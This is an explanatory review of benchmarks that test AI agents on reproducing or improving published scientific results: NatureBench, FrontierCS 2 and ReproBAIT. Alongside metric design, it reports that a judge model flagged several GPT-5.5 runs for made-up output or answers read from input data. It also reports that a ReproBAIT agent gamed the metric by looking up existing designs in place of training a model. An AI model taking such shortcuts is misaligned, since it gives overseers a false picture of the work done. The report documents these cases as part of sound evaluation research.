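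After each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks for shortcuts such as made-up output or answers read off the input data. A flagged run gets no score. Sonnet flagged 13 runs by GPT-5.5 and none by the two Claude Opus models. Because Sonnet is also a Claude model, it would be worth having people check a sample of its verdicts.

### The relative gap

The 90 tasks use 81 different main metrics, so NatureBench converts each result to a relative gap:

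g = direction × (agent's score − published score) / |published score|

The direction is +1 if a higher score is better and −1 if a lower one is. If an agent predicts stream temperatures with an average error of 1.04 degrees and the paper's average error was 1.3, then g = −(1.04 − 1.3)/1.3 = 0.2. Many tasks have several test sets, and g is averaged over them. An agent matches the paper if g is at least 0 and surpasses it if g is above 0.1.

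Surpassing a paper's score is easier on some metrics than on others. If the published accuracy is 95%, an agent would need an impossible accuracy of more than 104.5% to surpass it. If the paper had reported the same result as a 5% error rate, any error rate below 4.5% would surpass it. On any higher-is-better metric with a maximum of 1, no agent can surpass a published score above about 0.91. This limit may explain the results on the five relational reasoning tasks, where ten of the twelve models matched three papers and no model surpassed any.

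Very small published errors cause the opposite problem. If a paper reports an error of 0.001 and the agent gets 0.05, g is −49, and that one task lowers the agent's average over 90 tasks by more than half a point. Claude Opus 4.7's average gap was −4.54, but its median was −0.007. Wang and colleagues therefore sensibly rank agents by how often they match or surpass a paper.

| Model | Surpassed the paper | Matched or surpassed it |
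|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.8% | 47.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.6% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.4% | 44.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (lowest of twelve) | 1.1% | 13.3% |

These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the strongest agents at the end of the year would probably score higher.

### Reaching the score by another route

Wang and colleagues describe NatureBench as a test of discovery rather than reproduction, but their own analysis suggests that most of the successes fell short of discovery. They classified 900 runs by ten agents. In 45.5% of the runs that matched a paper, the agent turned the scientific problem into a standard prediction task and trained a familiar kind of model on it. Another 17.6% succeeded mainly through tuning, and only 8.3% used an alternative method that the agent had reasoned out from the science.

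Agents did somewhat better when their method belonged to the same broad family as the paper's, matching the published score in 37.7% of runs, compared with 29.6% otherwise. They rarely misunderstood the task. When they failed, the most common reason was a poor choice of method (45.1%), followed by too little time or computing power (24.4%).

While checking the benchmark, Wang and colleagues gave two models the papers and told them to follow the published methods. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published score or beat it on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, and free to use any method, it met the stricter target of fully matching the published score on 33. Some of the published methods probably take too long to carry out in four hours, whereas an agent that chooses its own method can pick one that fits the time. Judging by these results, an agent's success at reaching a paper's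 score is a poor guide to whether it can carry out the paper's method.

### FrontierCS 2: beating the deleted code

AutoExperiment removes functions from a paper's code and asks the agent to reproduce the original result. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also removes code, but the agent's replacement has to perform better than the original. It removes the code that implements the paper's main contribution and keeps it as a private reference. The agent gets the rest of the program and may edit only the files that held the deleted code.

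The 48 tasks cover 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics. One is an original code-breaking challenge, and the other 47 come from 44 papers, a few of which supply more than one task.

The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit new versions at any time and see their scores on a set of development tests. At the end, it chooses one version, and only that version runs on a hidden set of tests with, for example, different random seeds or database queries. An agent that has tuned its program too closely to the development tests can therefore still fail, so this is a better safeguard than NatureBench's.

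To pass, the final version must meet a threshold on every metric in every hidden test. Some thresholds allow a small loss, although news reports describe passing as beating the authors on everything. One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for generating AI video faster by estimating part of the calculation. The agent's version must take at most 96% as long as the authors' code, but it may score slightly worse on three measures of image quality.

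Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. The other eleven agents each passed fewer than half, and 16 tasks were passed by no agent. Each agent had one attempt per task, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from about 44% to 71%. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later leaderboard with 20 models lists two versions of Gemini 4 with 26 passes each. A lead of two tasks is too small to show that Opus 5.5 is better than either version.

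Mang and colleagues also estimate how hard the tasks are for these agents. In their statistical model, the probability that an agent beats the reference on one metric is

1 / (1 + e^(d − s))

where s is the agent's strength in that run and d is the difficulty of the metric. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. Since a pass requires every metric at once, a task with several metrics is usually harder than any one of them. The median task is about hard enough that the strongest agent would pass it half the time.

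Requiring agents to beat the original also gives some protection against contamination. The authors' code is public, and a model may well have memorized it. But if an agent reproduced the SVG-EAR code from memory, that code would take as long to run as the original, so the agent would miss the 96% threshold.

### Better designs and hidden costs

A FrontierCS 2 task on private information retrieval shows why it can be useful to leave the method open. Private information retrieval lets someone look up a database entry without the server learning which one. In the paper's design, each reply from the server includes one check value for every group of entries in the database. The user needs only one of these values, but asking for it alone would reveal something about the previous lookup. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the list with two checksums, using a technique from disk storage that can recover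 two lost pieces of data. Two checksums are enough because the user already knows the only two groups where a difference could arise. This made the replies much smaller without revealing anything more to the server.

A benchmark that scored how faithfully the agent followed the paper would have penalized this. On SA-Bench, for example, a program that replaces the paper's method with another gets a quarter of the credit for that claim.

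This solution didn't stand out in the metrics either. Most agents passed the task, some by saving only a few bytes, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher than Muse Wonder despite saving far less. Mang and colleagues found the idea only by reading the code.

Metrics can also miss tradeoffs. In another task, the agent redesigns a circuit that decides which packet of data a network device sends next. Opus 5.5 made the circuit faster by moving all its counters from memory into registers, which are quicker to access. Its design passed and got the highest score, but it was among the largest and can't handle priority lists as long as those the original was built for. Neither the pass rule nor the score counts circuit size. Gemini 4 Argon's circuit was also faster than the original, and it was about the same size.

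The strict pass rule can also reject good work. No agent passed the SVG-EAR task, though GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the authors' on every video and gave better images on average, because its image quality fell outside the limits in two videos. Most FrontierCS 2 runs that scored higher overall than the authors' code also failed because they missed a threshold on some metric or test. This strictness is appropriate for someone who depends on the worst case, but it is probably too harsh for someone who wants to know whether an agent improved on a published method.

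### ReproBAIT: rebuilding tools from a description

Some developers of AI tools for biology publish a paper but keep the code private, for commercial reasons or because the tool could be misused. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether withholding the code keeps others from rebuilding the tool. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks.

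The evaluation covers selected functions of three tools for designing proteins or other molecules. An agent receives training data, a fixed amount of time and computing power, and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. It has no internet access and may build the tool by any method. A separate computer scores the agent's tool on held-out data or on the designs the tool generates. The result is a percentage of the released tool's score on the same metric.

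Muthupandiyan and colleagues call this percentage "reproduction fidelity", but it measures performance rather than resemblance to the original, so a rebuilt tool can score over 100%. They don't take such scores as evidence of a better tool, because the agents were optimizing a single metric that covers only part of what the tool does.

Agents could reproduce a substantial part of the tested functions for some tools, but none clearly reproduced the most complex one. Giving agents the full paper helped modestly in one case and made no consistent difference in the others. The failures on the most complex tool are hard to interpret because the original training code also failed when the researchers ran it under the same limits. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that tool developers may need to be more cautious about what they publish. Three tools are too few to show which kinds are easy to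 rebuild.

One agent came close to or beat the released tool's score without doing the assigned task. It submitted a program that looked up existing designs instead of training a model to generate new ones. The metric gave this full credit because it measured only the quality of each design, not its origin. The researchers noticed by comparing the designs with known structures, and didn't count these attempts as reproductions.

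### Checking for memorization

If a model was trained on the full paper or its code, giving it only the abstract doesn't really limit its information. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore checked for signs of memorization in two ways. They used a model judge to check the records of all 72 scored attempts for details the agent hadn't been given. Where the original code was public, they also searched the agents' programs for long passages identical to it.

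The judge found clear signs of memory in seven attempts and possible signs in 17 more, mostly for the oldest and most widely copied of the three tools. Exact copying was limited. Muthupandiyan and colleagues call this moderate evidence of memorization and say it varies between agents.

Both checks can miss memorization. An agent can write a memorized method in new code, which a search for identical passages won't find, and it may use what it has memorized without mentioning it. The judge can also flag attempts that didn't rely on memorization. It flagged slightly more attempts when the agent had the full paper (14 of 36) than when it had only the abstract (10 of 36), perhaps because it misclassified some details from the paper as memorized. A correct flag doesn't show how much memorization helped. To measure that, researchers would need tools that no model could have seen, or a model trained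 without the papers in question.

### Does a matched score support the paper?

Most papers make a claim about why something works, and a score can't test that claim. Suppose a paper claims that including a molecule's three-dimensional shape improves predictions of whether it is toxic, and reports an accuracy of 80% with the shape and 75% without it. An agent could match the paper on NatureBench by reaching 80% with a large standard model that doesn't use the shape. But it wouldn't have tested the claim, because that requires comparing two models that differ only in whether they use the shape.

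An agent that did train both models might get 75% with the shape and 70% without it. It would fall short of the published score, but its result would support the paper's explanation because the improvement is the same size as in the paper.

If an agent matches a paper's score with an ordinary method, the paper's special method may not have been necessary. This may be true for some NatureBench tasks, since agents often succeeded with standard prediction models. But NatureBench scores agents on only one main metric per test set, and the paper's method may have been designed to do well on several. The agent may also have used newer techniques, and it could check its score on the test data as it worked.

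An agent's failure to match the score is also weak evidence against a paper. When Wang and colleagues gave their two models the papers, at least one model came close to the published result on 35 of the 90 tasks. For the other 55, the published score might be wrong, or the agent might have needed more skill or more than four hours. FrontierCS 2 removes part of this uncertainty because its designers run the authors' code to measure the score to beat, which means they repeat part of the original study before the agent starts work.
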